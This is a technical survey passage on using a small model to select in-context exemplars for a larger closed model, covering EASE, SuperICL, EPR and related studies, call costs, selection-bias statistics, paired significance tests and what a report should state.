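Some APIs have let developers *prefill* an answer, which means writing its first words for the model to continue. If an API offers both prefilling and log-probabilities, a developer can score any label by supplying its first few tokens, reading the probability of the next one, and repeating this to the end of the label. Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if a request includes a prefilled answer, so the firm can't score labels this way or use prefilling to make each answer start with the right bracket. Anthropic recommends putting instructions in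 the system prompt instead.

Developers can't switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, and the model determines when and how much to reason. Any reasoning counts towards the cap on output length. If the firm sets a low cap because its labels are short, a reply may end before the label begins, and the firm would then wrongly blame the exemplars.

Retrieved exemplars can also cause errors in long conversations. If they are in the system prompt and change with every command, the text before the earlier turns changes too. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects a request that includes the model's earlier reasoning if this text has changed. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* says that its API instead drops the earlier reasoning, which may make the answers worse. For a test, the firm can avoid both problems by starting a new conversation for every command.

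### EASE: searching with the target's answers

The selector can choose the exemplars without any calls to the target, as EPR does, but its choices may suit the selector better than the target. *Prompt Optimization with EASE?*, by Wu, Lin and colleagues, instead bases the choice entirely on the target's answers.

EASE looks for one ordered sequence of exemplars to use with every query. It scores a sequence by the target's average accuracy on a *validation set*, a group of labelled questions kept aside for choosing between prompts. It needs nothing from the target but text. Testing every sequence is impossible, since 100 candidates and five places in the prompt already allow 100⁵, or ten billion, sequences. EASE picks the few worth testing like this:

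1. Run some random sequences on the target and record their validation scores.
2. With an embedding model, turn the full text of each sequence into a list of numbers. The same exemplars in another order give a different list.
3. Train a small neural network to predict the score from the list.
4. Draw a large batch of new sequences and keep those whose exemplars are most like the validation questions.
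5. From these, pick the sequence with the highest upper confidence bound, run it on the target and record its score.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when the budget runs out. Return the sequence with the best score so far.

The upper confidence bound is

UCB(E) = m(E) + ν · σ(E)

where m(E) is the network's predicted score for sequence E, σ(E) is its uncertainty about that prediction, and ν is a constant that sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose ν is 1. A sequence with a predicted score of 70% and an uncertainty of 2 points gets 72. Another, with a prediction of 66% and an uncertainty of 8 points, gets 74, so EASE tests it first. It looks worse, but it may turn out much better, and the network will learn more from the result.

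The filter in step 4 uses *optimal transport*, which matches the items in one group to those in another so that the average distance between matched items is as small as possible. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine similarity of their encodings. Suppose one exemplar has a distance of 0.1 from the first validation question and 0.6 from the second, and another exemplar has distances of 0.5 and 0.2. Matching the first exemplar to the first question and the second to the second gives the lowest average, (0.1 + 0.2)/2, or 0.15. The other matching averages 0.55. EASE keeps the sequences with the lowest averages. It can encode each exemplar once and reuse the result, so the filter lets it search hundreds of times more sequences than it could practically encode whole.

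EASE matched or beat the simplest alternative, Best-of-N, which tests random sequences and keeps the best. It scored 30% against 20% on a categorisation task, 73.3% against 70.0% on counting objects, and 56.7% against 51.7% on judging how similar two sentences are. The two tied on antonyms and sentiment. The scores suggest a test set of twenty questions, so the ten-point gap on categorisation amounts to two questions. These results are weak evidence that the network and the filter add much to random search with the same scoring.

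Wu and colleagues prefer a fixed sequence partly for privacy, because retrieval sends the vendor more of the customer's data. With retrieval, a large part of the firm's 16,000 commands would eventually pass through the API, while a fixed prompt would reveal only its forty examples and whatever was sent during the search. This could matter if the examples contain customers' own words, and Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2. Like influence scores, EASE suits tasks with few labels or with data too sensitive to send in bulk.

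### A hybrid: the selector shortlists and the target decides

The firm can use the selector to cut thousands of possibilities to a handful, then use the target's answers to choose among those. The candidates don't have to be fixed sets of exemplars. For the voice assistant, they could be eight rules for retrieving them, such as EPR alone, EPR with a penalty for repetition, or either one with twenty exemplars instead of forty. The procedure would be:

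1. Divide the labelled commands into a pool for exemplars, a validation set of 200 and a test set of 500.
2. Score the pool with the selector and train the retriever.
3. Write down eight candidates, including at least one that doesn't depend on the selector, such as BM25.
4. Run all eight on the same 200 validation commands through the target.
5. Take the one with the most correct answers to the test set.

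The BM25 candidate guards against a selector whose scores don't suit the target. It doesn't help with exemplars that both the selector and BM25 miss, which is a limitation of not searching with the target.

Step 4 takes 1,600 calls. The firm could halve that by testing all eight candidates on the first 50 commands, the best four on the next 50, and the best two on the last 100. This still tests the two finalists on all 200 commands, but a cut after only 50 will sometimes remove the best candidate by chance. The saving is worth that risk when calls are expensive or the candidates differ a good deal.

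### SuperICL: the small model's predictions in the prompt

*Small Models are Valuable Plug-ins for Large Language Models* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the small model to help answer the query instead of to choose exemplars. Its method, SuperICL, fine-tunes the small model on the whole training set and then draws exemplars at random. Each exemplar in the prompt includes the small model's predicted label and confidence, followed by the correct label. The query comes last, also with a prediction and a confidence, and the target model writes the final label.

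In one of their queries, the task is to judge whether two sentences about a court case are equivalent. In one sentence, Muhammad may be a witness at a hearing for Malvo, and in the other, Malvo will be a witness at a hearing for Muhammad. The small model, RoBERTa-large, predicted "equivalent" with a confidence of 0.82. The target, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, overrode that prediction with the correct answer, "not equivalent".

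On eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the target averaged 81.3 with 32 ordinary exemplars, the small model alone averaged 88.7, and the two together averaged 89.9. Most of the improvement came from the small model. On MRPC, the task in the example, accuracy fell from 86.0% to 83.6% when Xu and colleagues removed the exemplars and kept only the small model's prediction for the query, and to 65.7% when they removed that prediction but kept the exemplars.

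The target changed the small model's answer on 12.5% of MRPC questions, and about 65% of those changes were correct. On MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, it changed only 0.22% of the answers. That can raise accuracy by at most 0.22 points, but the reported gain is 0.63, so the smallest gains are doubtful. The target can also lower accuracy where it is weak. On sentence pairs in Urdu, which the target handled badly by itself, the combination scored 57.9%, compared with 63.6% for the small model alone.

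The target in these tests is several years old, and a current one would probably add more. But the firm has 16,000 labelled commands, enough to fine-tune a small model that might label commands well on its own. If the firm tries SuperICL, it should also test the small model alone, because otherwise it will credit the target with answers that were only copied from the small model. A SuperICL score also doesn't measure what the target can do from exemplars alone.

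### Counting the calls

| Procedure | Calls to the target before the final test |
|---|---|
| Selector alone | none |
| EASE, 100 sequences on 200 commands | 20,000 |
| Hybrid, 8 candidates on 200 commands | 1,600 |
| SuperICL | none |
| EPR with the target as its own selector | 800,000 |

After that, each procedure makes one call for each new command, though SuperICL makes another if the firm wants an explanation of an overruled label. Calls differ in cost. EASE's 20,000 calls would each carry about 2,000 tokens of exemplars, or 40 million in all, which would cost $320 at Claude Fable 5.2's standard input rate. Every call for a given sequence begins with the same exemplars, so most of that input could come from stored text at $0.20 per million tokens, or about $8, plus the charge for storing it. If the target wrote 200 tokens per call including its reasoning, which is a guess, output would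 add $160 at $40 per million. Long reasoning could therefore keep a search expensive even if storing the exemplars made the input cheap.

None of these calls is urgent. OpenAI takes 30% off its token prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and some other models when the customer can wait two hours for an answer, and 40% for eight hours.

Vendors' own small models are also now cheap enough to compete with the open-weight selector. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Luna in September at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At 100 tokens in and 50 out per run, EPR's 800,000 runs would cost $28, so the open-weight selector now has only a small cost advantage over Luna. Luna also returns log-probabilities with reasoning off, but the firm still couldn't get a full score for a label that Luna didn't write. An open-weight selector gives that score and keeps the data in-house while it scores the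 pool.

### Why the winning set looks better than it is

Suppose the firm tests eight sets of exemplars on 200 questions, and all eight are equally good, with a true accuracy of 50%. Chance will still spread their scores. The standard error of each score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points

The highest of eight independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.42 standard errors above the mean. The winner will therefore score about 55%, and the firm will see a 5-point gain that isn't real.

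The more exemplar sets a search tests, the more the highest score tends to overstate how good the winning set is. If 100 sets were equally good, the top scorer would look about 9 points better than it is when tested on 200 questions, and about 28 points better when tested on 20. EASE returns the sequence with the highest validation score in its search, so the score is too high for the same reason, even if the sequence is good.

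The inflation is usually smaller than these figures because the errors aren't independent. Some questions are hard with any exemplars, so the scores of different sets tend to rise and fall together. If their chance errors had a correlation of 0.75, the best of the eight scores would be inflated by 2.5 points instead of 5. Real differences between the sets also reduce the inflation. The firm can't rely on either effect because it doesn't know the correlation or the true differences.

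Picking the top scorer is still sensible, but the firm shouldn't report the score used to make that choice. A test set not used in the selection gives an unbiased estimate, and running the winner on 500 new questions takes 500 calls. This works only once, because if the firm adjusts the retriever after seeing the test score and then reuses the test set, that set has become another validation set.

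Near-duplicates can undo the separation between the exemplar pool and the test set. Two customers may phrase a command almost identically, and if one version is in the pool and the other in the test set, retrieval will put the answer in the prompt. The firm should remove such pairs before dividing the data.

### The arms of the test

A fair test runs the same questions through several versions of the prompt, called *arms*, that differ only in how the firm chose the exemplars.

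| Arm | Exemplars in the prompt | What a gain over the arm above shows |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | |
| Random | drawn from the pool by chance | the target benefits from seeing the task and the notation |
| BM25 | those sharing most words with the query | relevance to the query helps |
| Selector | chosen with the small model's scores | the selector adds something to a free search method |
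| Native | chosen with the target's own answers | the selector missed exemplars that suit the target |

Every arm needs the same instruction and layout. Every arm except zero-shot also needs the same number of exemplars, ordered by the same rule. If EPR's prompt puts the best exemplar last and BM25's puts it first, a difference in their results might come from the order. The reasoning effort has to match too, and the firm should set it explicitly, because Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium and Claude Fable 5.2 to high.

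If the other arms retrieve exemplars for each query, the random arm should also draw new ones for each query, so that a test of 500 questions averages over 500 draws. If the firm is testing one fixed set, it should compare it with several fixed random sets, because a single unlucky draw can lower the score by many points, as it did for GPT-3 on film reviews.

The native arm is the expensive one to run. A scaled-down version could take 1,000 training commands with ten candidates each and run all 10,000 pairs on the target. The firm would mark each answer right or wrong and train a retriever on the marks. It would then train a second retriever on the selector's scores for the same pairs, so that the two differ only in their training labels. The target's marks are coarser than the selector's probabilities, so the native arm might lose. That would show only that graded scores are more useful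 than right-or-wrong marks at this budget.

Running all five arms on 500 questions takes 2,500 calls. The firm should alternate between the arms instead of running them one after another, so that any change the vendor makes to the model during the test affects all five alike.

### When the share of gain retained misleads

The share of gain retained, (S − B)/(N − B), depends heavily on the baseline B. Suppose the target scores 0% zero-shot because it has never seen the notation, 40% with random exemplars, 50% with BM25's, 55% with the selector's (S) and 65% with native ones (N). The share is then 85% over zero-shot, 60% over random and 33% over BM25. A seller of the selector would naturally quote 85%, but 33% is the relevant figure for a firm that already has BM25.

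The share also becomes unstable when native selection gains little. Suppose the baseline gets 400 of 500 questions right, the selector 405 and native selection 410. The share is 5/10, or 50%. If the selector had answered five more questions correctly, the share would be 100%, and with five fewer it would be zero. A difference of five questions can easily arise by chance. The gain in points is more informative here because it shows that there was little to retain.

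Averages over several tasks can hide this. Suppose the selector gains 12 points on one task where native selection gains 20, and 1.5 points on another where native selection gains 0.5. The selector's gains are 60% and 300% of the native gains, which average 180%. Dividing the selector's total gain by the native total gives 13.5/20.5, or 66%, which is a much fairer summary.

A share above 100% usually means that the native search was short or that chance favoured the selector. N, the score with native selection, depends on how well that search was done, so a weak search makes the selector look good. N must also come from the test set, because a validation score that won a search is inflated and would make the share too low.

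The *bootstrap* gives a range for the share. The firm draws 500 questions at random from its 500, allowing repeats, and recalculates the share. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the range. Chlenski and colleagues also used 1,000 resamples to compare models. If the range runs from −40% to 210%, the test was too small to support any statement about the share, even if the selector's gain over the baseline is clear.

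### A paired test

Suppose the firm tests the same 500 commands with BM25's exemplars and then with the selector's. With the selector's, 60 wrong answers become right and 40 right answers become wrong. The other 400 are right both times or wrong both times. The gain in accuracy is (60 − 40)/500, or 4 percentage points.

The 400 unchanged commands don't show which arm is better, so the test uses only the 100 that changed. If the two arms were equally good, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. A hundred tosses give 50 heads on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Sixty is two standard deviations above that. Written as a formula, with b for the commands that became right and c for those that became wrong:

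z = (b − c) / √(b + c) = 20 / √100 = 2

Statisticians call this McNemar's test. By chance, z is 2 or more in either direction a little less than once in twenty tests. Calculating the coin-toss probability exactly, instead of approximating it with a bell curve, gives slightly more than once in twenty, so the result is right at the customary threshold. The 95% range for the gain is about 0.1 to 7.9 points. The selector probably helps, but the firm can't tell from this whether it helps a lot.

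Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the arms had scored 50% and 54% on two different groups of 500 commands, z would be only about 1.3, because one group might have been easier. A report that gives only the two percentages omits the numbers needed for the paired test.

Even 500 commands are rather few. If the true gain is 4 points and a fifth of the answers change, a test of this size will give a z of 2 or more only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes nearly 1,000 commands. The test is also valid only if the firm decided in advance which two arms to compare. Five arms make ten pairs, and someone who reports only the best-looking pair will often get a z of 2 when there is no true difference.

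Because the target's answers vary from run to run, some of the 100 changes would have happened with identical exemplars. The firm can find out how many by running one arm twice. This variation tends to push answers both ways equally, so it doesn't bias the gain, but it makes a real gain harder to detect.

### What a report must state

Someone judging a claim that a small model chose good exemplars for a closed one needs these details:

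- the target's exact model name, the platform, the dates of the test, and the reasoning effort and sampling settings
- the selector's name and version, and the score it used
- the sizes of the pool, validation set and test set, and how the tester removed duplicates
- the number, order and layout of the exemplars, with one complete prompt
- how many candidates the tester tried on the target, and on which questions
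- the score of every arm, and for the main comparison the number of questions that changed in each direction
- how native selection worked and how many calls it took
- how the tester marked answers, including refusals, empty replies and labels in the wrong format

A model name doesn't always identify a fixed model. OpenAI regularly changes the model behind the name "chat-latest", most recently on November 24. OpenAI lists the default snapshot of GPT-6 Astra as "gpt-6-astra", with no date. In such cases, the date of the test is the only record of which version answered.

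Testers should report refusals separately because another model may have answered in the target's place. Claude Fable 5.2 has safety classifiers that can decline a request, and an optional Anthropic setting automatically passes declined requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. This setting is useful in a product, but testers should switch it off and count the refusals. Otherwise, the score will combine results from two models.

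## Results when a small model chooses for a larger one

The earliest test of transfer is still the most useful for the firm because it includes MTOP commands and closed models. Later work covers more tasks and target models but usually omits at least one of the experimental conditions needed to measure how much the selector contributed.

### GPT-Neo choosing for GPT-J, GPT-3 and Codex

Rubin and colleagues trained EPR on GPT-Neo's scores and gave the exemplars it retrieved to three larger models. GPT-J has 6 billion weights and was trained on the same collection of text as GPT-Neo. GPT-3 and Codex, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on code, have 175 billion weights each, and both were closed. Rubin and colleagues had to pay for every call to these two, so they drew 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, MTOP, BREAK and SMCalFlow, and ran each model once. SMCalFlow consists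 of requests about calendars, weather, places and people, labeled with short programs.

| Target | Task | Random | BM25 | Label overlap | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | BREAK | 3.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 31.5 |
| GPT-J | MTOP | 8.8 | 56.6 | 58.0 | 65.4 |
| GPT-J | SMCalFlow | 10.6 | 50.4 | 50.9 | 57.4 |
| GPT-3 | BREAK | 4.2 | 20.1 | 21.3 | 25.3 |
| GPT-3 | MTOP | 7.6 | 52.5 | 54.8 | 62.6 |
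| GPT-3 | SMCalFlow | 5.8 | 35.3 | 41.6 | 46.5 |
| Codex | BREAK | 8.9 | 24.5 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Codex | MTOP | 10.8 | 60.6 | 59.4 | 66.1 |
| Codex | SMCalFlow | 7.2 | 45.1 | 48.7 | 50.3 |

The selector's exemplars beat BM25's in all nine rows, by 4.8 to 11.2 points, and each gain is more than twice its standard error. Most of the improvement over random exemplars still came from BM25, which is plain keyword search. When GPT-3 labelled MTOP commands, BM25 accounted for 45 of the 55 points gained.

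The retriever in the "label overlap" column comes closer to EPR's results. Rubin and colleagues trained it on shared words in the labels instead of a language model's scores. EPR's lead over it ranges from 7.8 points for GPT-3 on MTOP to 1.6 for Codex on SMCalFlow, and the 1.6-point lead could easily be chance. A firm with structured labels could build this retriever first and then measure what the selector adds.

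A model doesn't seem to need the same training text as GPT-Neo to benefit from its choices. Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-J, which was trained on the same text, gained 6.9 points over BM25, while GPT-3, which wasn't, gained 8.8. GPT-3's gain was at least as large as GPT-Neo's own, which was 8.4 on the same questions. Codex gained 5.2.

### Compared with native selection

On BREAK, Rubin and colleagues also used GPT-J and Codex to score the candidates themselves. GPT-J reached 33.6% with its own choices, compared with 31.5% with GPT-Neo's. Codex reached 29.3% with its own and 29.5% with GPT-Neo's.

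GPT-J therefore retained 93% of the native gain over random exemplars, (31.5 − 3.3)/(33.6 − 3.3), but only 70% of the gain over BM25, (31.5 − 26.7)/(33.6 − 26.7). The difference between the two GPT-J scores is 2.1 points, and its standard error is

√(0.315 × 0.685/1000 + 0.336 × 0.664/1000) = 0.021, or 2.1 points

The gap is about one standard error, too small for the test to show whether native selection was better at all. The share over BM25 would be 53% if GPT-J's true native score were one standard error higher, and 100% if it were one standard error lower. A paired test would be more precise, but it would require more data than the published percentages.

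Codex is the only closed model with a native score in the experiments covered here. Three later papers allow the same comparison on open target models.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-Neo choose exemplars by their GenICL method and gave them to LLaMA-7B. The results nearly matched those from exemplars LLaMA-7B had chosen itself on three tasks: writing a sentence from a few given words (CommonGen), turning structured data into text (E2E NLG) and judging film reviews (SST-2). On PAWS, which tests whether two similar sentences mean the same, LLaMA-7B scored 59.3% with GPT-Neo's choices and 63.9% with its own, a loss of 4.6 points. When they repeated the test with LLaMA-3.2-3B, the loss was 6.7 points on PAWS and 1.1 or less on the other tasks. LLaMA-3.2-3B is hardly bigger than GPT-Neo, so a difference in size can't be the reason for the loss on PAWS.

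In a test of LLM-R, Wang and colleagues changed only the model that ranked the candidates. LLaMA-7B averaged 66.0 over 30 datasets when GPT-Neo ranked them and 65.7 when LLaMA-7B ranked them itself. Repeated runs with random exemplars varied by about 0.2, so the two rankings were about equally good. Merging the training data from both models gave an average of 66.3.

The third comparison uses GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) look for one set of four exemplars to use with every query. For each task, they add ten new tokens to a small model's vocabulary and train only those tokens to act like an instruction. They then score each candidate exemplar by how strongly it leads the model to predict those tokens, and keep the top four. Llama 2 7B solved 19.3% of the problems with exemplars it had chosen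 this way, and 15.9% with exemplars chosen by GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights.

| Method | Selector and target | Task | Baseline | Selector | Native | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPR | GPT-Neo for GPT-J | BREAK | 26.7 | 31.5 | 33.6 | 70% |
| EPR | GPT-Neo for Codex | BREAK | 24.5 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 104% |
| LLM-R | GPT-Neo for LLaMA-7B | 30 datasets | 61.3 | 66.0 | 65.7 | 107% |
| GenICL | GPT-Neo for LLaMA-7B | CommonGen | 38.3 | 40.8 | 41.0 | 93% |
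| GenICL | GPT-Neo for LLaMA-7B | E2E NLG | 53.8 | 55.3 | 55.1 | 115% |
| GenICL | GPT-Neo for LLaMA-7B | SST-2 | 84.7 | 94.0 | 95.0 | 90% |
| GenICL | GPT-Neo for LLaMA-7B | PAWS | 56.5 | 59.3 | 63.9 | 38% |
| Learned tokens | GPT2-XL for Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 13.1 | 15.9 | 19.3 | 45% |

The baseline is BM25, except for GSM8K, where it is nearest neighbours from a sentence encoder. The LLM-R row is the strongest evidence because it averages 30 datasets. The GSM8K row is the weakest because its gap to native selection is only about seven problems in a test set of 200.

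Both low shares came from selectors that were bad at the task. GPT-Neo reached only 60.5% on PAWS with the best exemplars it could find, where random guessing would get about 50%. GPT2-XL solved fewer than one in ten of the maths problems even after training its extra tokens. A model that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones probably can't identify the exemplars that teach the difference. Two results are weak evidence for a rule, but the firm could easily check how many commands the small model labels correctly with good exemplars before trusting it as a selector.

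### Thirty datasets and GPT-3.5-turbo

Wang and colleagues also gave three other models the exemplars chosen by LLM-R, which was trained on LLaMA-7B's rankings. GPT-Neo's average score rose from 54.4 with BM25's exemplars to 61.8 with LLM-R's, and LLaMA-13B's rose from 64.6 to 68.8. The average for GPT-3.5-turbo, the only closed model of the three, rose from 74.7 to 75.1.

That gain of 0.4 came mainly from the three datasets of questions that GPT-3.5-turbo had to answer from memory, where it improved by 4.0 points. Changes on the other 27 datasets nearly cancelled out, with gains of 1.5 on commonsense questions and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and losses of 2.0 on paraphrases and 1.2 on working out what a pronoun refers to. One of the three datasets is Natural Questions, where Wang and colleagues found that some test questions are rewordings of training questions,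 so part of the gain may come from retrieving these near-duplicates.

Only the comparison between retrievers is reliable here. GPT-3.5-turbo's API returned no log-probabilities, so Wang and colleagues had to rewrite every task as text generation. As a result, the model's scores can't be compared with those of the other two.

### Exemplars from other tasks

In *UPRISE*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a selector can help when a firm has no labelled examples of a new task. They trained a retriever on GPT-Neo's scores, much as in EPR, then had it choose three exemplars from other types of task. The table gives each target's gain in points over a prompt with no exemplars.

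| Task type | BLOOM-7.1B | OPT-66B | Davinci | text-davinci-001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | +1.2 | +1.6 | +1.3 | +7.7 |
| Questions from memory | +2.2 | +3.3 | +3.6 | +3.8 |
| Paraphrase | +11.1 | +9.9 | +6.8 | +11.7 |
| Does one sentence follow? | +0.3 | +1.5 | +1.3 | −3.3 |
| Sentiment | +1.8 | +2.0 | +8.5 | +0.6 |
| Commonsense | 0.0 | +1.4 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| Pronoun reference | −2.4 | −5.1 | −2.4 | −3.5 |

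Davinci is the original GPT-3, and text-davinci-001 is a version that OpenAI fine-tuned. Cheng and colleagues summarise transfer in a single average that leaves out the last two rows, where the exemplars had little effect or did harm. All four targets also got worse on PAWS, by 0.9 to 7.9 points, but the paraphrase row doesn't show this because they improved a great deal on an easier paraphrase test.

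The baseline is the weak point of these results, because Cheng and colleagues compared other ways of choosing exemplars only with GPT-Neo as the answering model. In that comparison, three random exemplars from the right task came within 3 points of the retrieved ones on four of the five task types they tried, and beat them by 11 points on sentiment. A few labelled examples of the firm's own task may therefore help more than carefully chosen examples from other tasks.

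They also tested ChatGPT on three sets of questions about factual accuracy. Its score rose from 47% to 83% on claims about Covid-19 and from 51% to 56% on general claims, and stayed at 86.3% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong. The Covid-19 gain is the largest for a closed model in any of this work. But there was no comparison with random exemplars, so the gain could have come from showing ChatGPT any true-or-false question with its answer.

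### One exemplar from a mixed pool

Iter and colleagues used their cross-entropy method, with the 3-billion-parameter T-Few as selector, to pick one exemplar per query for three sizes of GPT-3. Compared with using the nearest neighbour as the exemplar, their method raised the average score over eight datasets from 33.9 to 37.1 for Babbage, from 41.0 to 46.0 for Curie, and from 62.9 to 64.8 for text-davinci-003, the largest.

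They estimated the standard deviation of a score at 0.7 points for Curie and 1.1 for text-davinci-003. Curie's gain is clearly real. For text-davinci-003, if the nearest-neighbour score varies as much as the other, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the gain of 1.9 is only slightly more than one standard deviation. That model gained 7.4 points on questions about stories but lost 1.2 on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ.

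The candidates came from all eight datasets mixed together, so a random exemplar was from the wrong dataset seven times out of eight. The cross-entropy method picked an exemplar from the right type of task for 90% of queries, and the nearest-neighbour method did so for 78%. Some of the gain must come from picking the right type of task. The firm wouldn't get that part of the gain, because its pool holds only its own commands.

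### One set for every query

Wang, Zhu and colleagues ran their main test on eight classification tasks. For each task, GPT2-large, which has 774 million weights, picked four exemplars out of 100, and the researchers used the same four exemplars to prompt eight models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 series.

| Target | Random | Nearest neighbours | Selector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 53.7 | 56.8 | 61.2 |
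| GPT-2, 355M | 56.2 | 60.3 | 62.6 |
| GPT-2, 774M (the selector itself) | 57.4 | 59.7 | 64.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5B | 56.7 | 60.0 | 65.1 |
| GPT-3, 350M | 56.8 | 61.3 | 64.2 |
| GPT-3, 1.3B | 57.7 | 62.4 | 66.9 |
| GPT-3, 6.7B | 62.3 | 66.8 | 69.2 |
| GPT-3, 175B | 62.4 | 63.7 | 66.6 |

Surprisingly, a fixed set of exemplars beats exemplars retrieved afresh for each query on every model in the table, though some of this result may be an artefact. On CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical, the selected exemplars brought five of these models and one from another family, GPT-J, to between 68.9% and 69.1%. Such different models are unlikely to score so closely unless each gives the same answer for nearly every sentence. GPT2-large even scored 69.2% when Wang, Zhu and colleagues replaced the labels with random words. Scores repeat in a similar way on two hate-speech tasks, which have only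 87 test questions each. On the other five tasks, the average gain over random exemplars is still about 6 points, compared with 7 on all eight, so the main finding holds.

Outside the GPT-2 and GPT-3 series, the same exemplars helped less. Among models with 6 to 7 billion weights, they added 6.9 points over random exemplars for GPT-3, 3.9 for GPT-J, 1.9 for Meta's OPT and 1.2 for LLaMA. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that exemplars transfer best between models with similar training text. LLaMA's result is weak evidence for this, because with random exemplars it averaged only 36.4% and scored 4.4% on a task with four possible answers, which is far worse than guessing and suggests that the prompt format didn't suit it.

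On GSM8K, ChatGPT solved 76.5% of the problems with random exemplars, 78.1% with nearest neighbours, 80.4% with exemplars chosen by GPT2-XL and 81.2% with exemplars chosen by Llama 2 7B. The difference between GPT2-XL's choices and nearest neighbours is four or five problems out of 200.

*Active Example Selection for In-Context Learning* (2022) reports the most clearly disappointing result. Zhang, Feng and Tan used reinforcement learning to train a small network to choose which four unlabelled texts to label as exemplars. They tried 2,000 random sequences of texts on a GPT-2 model with 345 million weights and credited each text with the accuracy it added. The method worked well on GPT-2, where accuracy was 71.4% on tasks the network had trained on, against 59.6% for random exemplars, and 65.4% on tasks it hadn't. On GPT-3, the gain was about 1 point for Ada, the smallest version, and results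 were mixed for Babbage and Curie, the only other versions they tested.

Some of the qualities that made exemplars good for GPT-2 seem specific to that model. On product reviews, GPT-2 scored 87.8% with four positive exemplars and 83.3% with a balanced set. When sorting questions into six types, it did best with exemplars of exactly two types. A selector that learns such patterns will also use them to choose exemplars for the target model, where they may not help.

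### Gains and the size of the target

| Source | Baseline | Gain in points for each target |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues | BM25 | GPT-J 6.9, GPT-3 8.8, Codex 5.2 |
| Wang and colleagues | BM25 | GPT-Neo 7.4, LLaMA-13B 4.2, GPT-3.5-turbo 0.4 |
| Iter and colleagues | nearest neighbour | Babbage 3.2, Curie 5.0, text-davinci-003 1.9 |
| Wang, Zhu and colleagues | nearest neighbours | GPT-3 350M 2.9, 1.3B 4.5, 6.7B 2.4, 175B 2.9 |
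| Cheng and colleagues | no exemplars | BLOOM 2.0, OPT 2.1, Davinci 3.0, text-davinci-001 2.3 |
| Zhang, Feng and Tan | random | Ada about 1, Babbage and Curie mixed |

Larger target models don't always gain less. GPT-3 gained more than GPT-J in Rubin and colleagues' test, and Curie gained more than the smaller Babbage in Iter and colleagues'. In the LLM-R results, gains fell sharply as the target's score with BM25 rose. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-Neo started at 47.6 and gained 23.9 points, LLaMA-13B started at 67.0 and gained 9.8, and GPT-3.5-turbo started at 78.1 and gained 1.5. Although GPT-3 is large, it got only 20% to 53% of Rubin and colleagues' questions right with BM25, because the task uses an unfamiliar notation that can't be guessed.

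A small gain can mean that the selector's choices didn't suit the target, or that no choice of exemplars would have made much difference. Zhang, Feng and Tan's results suggest that the second explanation is right for at least some tasks. They gave each model five random sets of exemplars and corrected for its bias towards particular labels. On film reviews, GPT-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.7 points across the five sets. Babbage averaged 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. With so little variation, hardly any selector could have helped Babbage on that task. But when Babbage sorted news by topic, the standard deviation was 6.1 points, so a better choice of exemplars could have helped more.

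Testing GPT-3.5-turbo with exemplars it chose itself would settle which explanation is right for that model, but Wang and colleagues didn't run that test. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, is the newest closed target model in these studies.

### Why the exemplars carry over

One explanation is that a good exemplar contains the structure of the correct answer, and any capable model can copy it. GPT-Neo's labels for MTOP commands mostly repeated a structure from the prompt, and Rubin and colleagues looked for the same copying on their other two tasks. They blanked out every part of a label that also appears in the command, so that the labels for "call Zoey's wife" and "phone Omar's brother" have the same pattern. They then checked whether the pattern of GPT-Neo's answer occurred in any of its exemplars.

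| Task | Answers that repeat a pattern | Correct when repeated | Correct when new |
|---|---|---|---|
| BREAK | 41.1% | 58.0% | 14.5% |
| MTOP | 84.5% | 71.6% | 23.4% |
| SMCalFlow | 81.2% | 62.4% | 20.6% |

On BREAK, where the researchers checked, the copied pattern mostly came from the exemplars that EPR ranked highest. If larger models copy too, the selector should help most on tasks where copying is most common. This held for GPT-J and for GPT-3, which gained 5.2 points over BM25 on BREAK, 10.1 on MTOP and 11.2 on SMCalFlow, but not for Codex, which gained about 5 points on each. These are only three tasks, and nobody counted copied patterns in the larger models' answers. The accuracy figures also don't prove that copying makes answers correct, since common patterns are easier to get right and more likely to appear in the prompt.

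Copying of patterns can't explain gains on tasks with one-word labels. Any balanced handful of film reviews contains both "positive" and "negative", yet some handfuls work much better than others. Wang, Zhu and colleagues propose that exemplars tell the model which task it is doing. In their account, the model's answer is an average over the tasks it might be facing. They write it as an integral, which comes to the same thing as this sum:

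P(y | exemplars, x) = Σₜ P(y | t, x) · P(t | exemplars, x)

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 if the task is sentiment and 0.1 if it is something else. If the exemplars lead the model to assign sentiment a probability of 0.6, the correct answer gets 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. If they raise the probability of sentiment to 0.95, the correct answer gets 0.86. Exemplars that help one model identify the task should also help another model that learned about tasks from similar text.

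Their controls on GPT2-large fit this. With real labels, the selected exemplars raised the average from 57.4 to 64.8. When they swapped each label for a fixed random word, the gain shrank to 3.0 points, and when they gave each exemplar a label at random, it vanished. The selected exemplars therefore help by showing how inputs go with labels, and typical inputs alone aren't enough. One of UPRISE's examples fits as well. ChatGPT wrongly rejected the statement that there was no *sibling* duo named Sonny & Cher, even though it correctly described the pair as husband and wife. It got the question right after seeing an exemplar about the price of gold, whose only similarity to the query is that both ask whether a statement is true.

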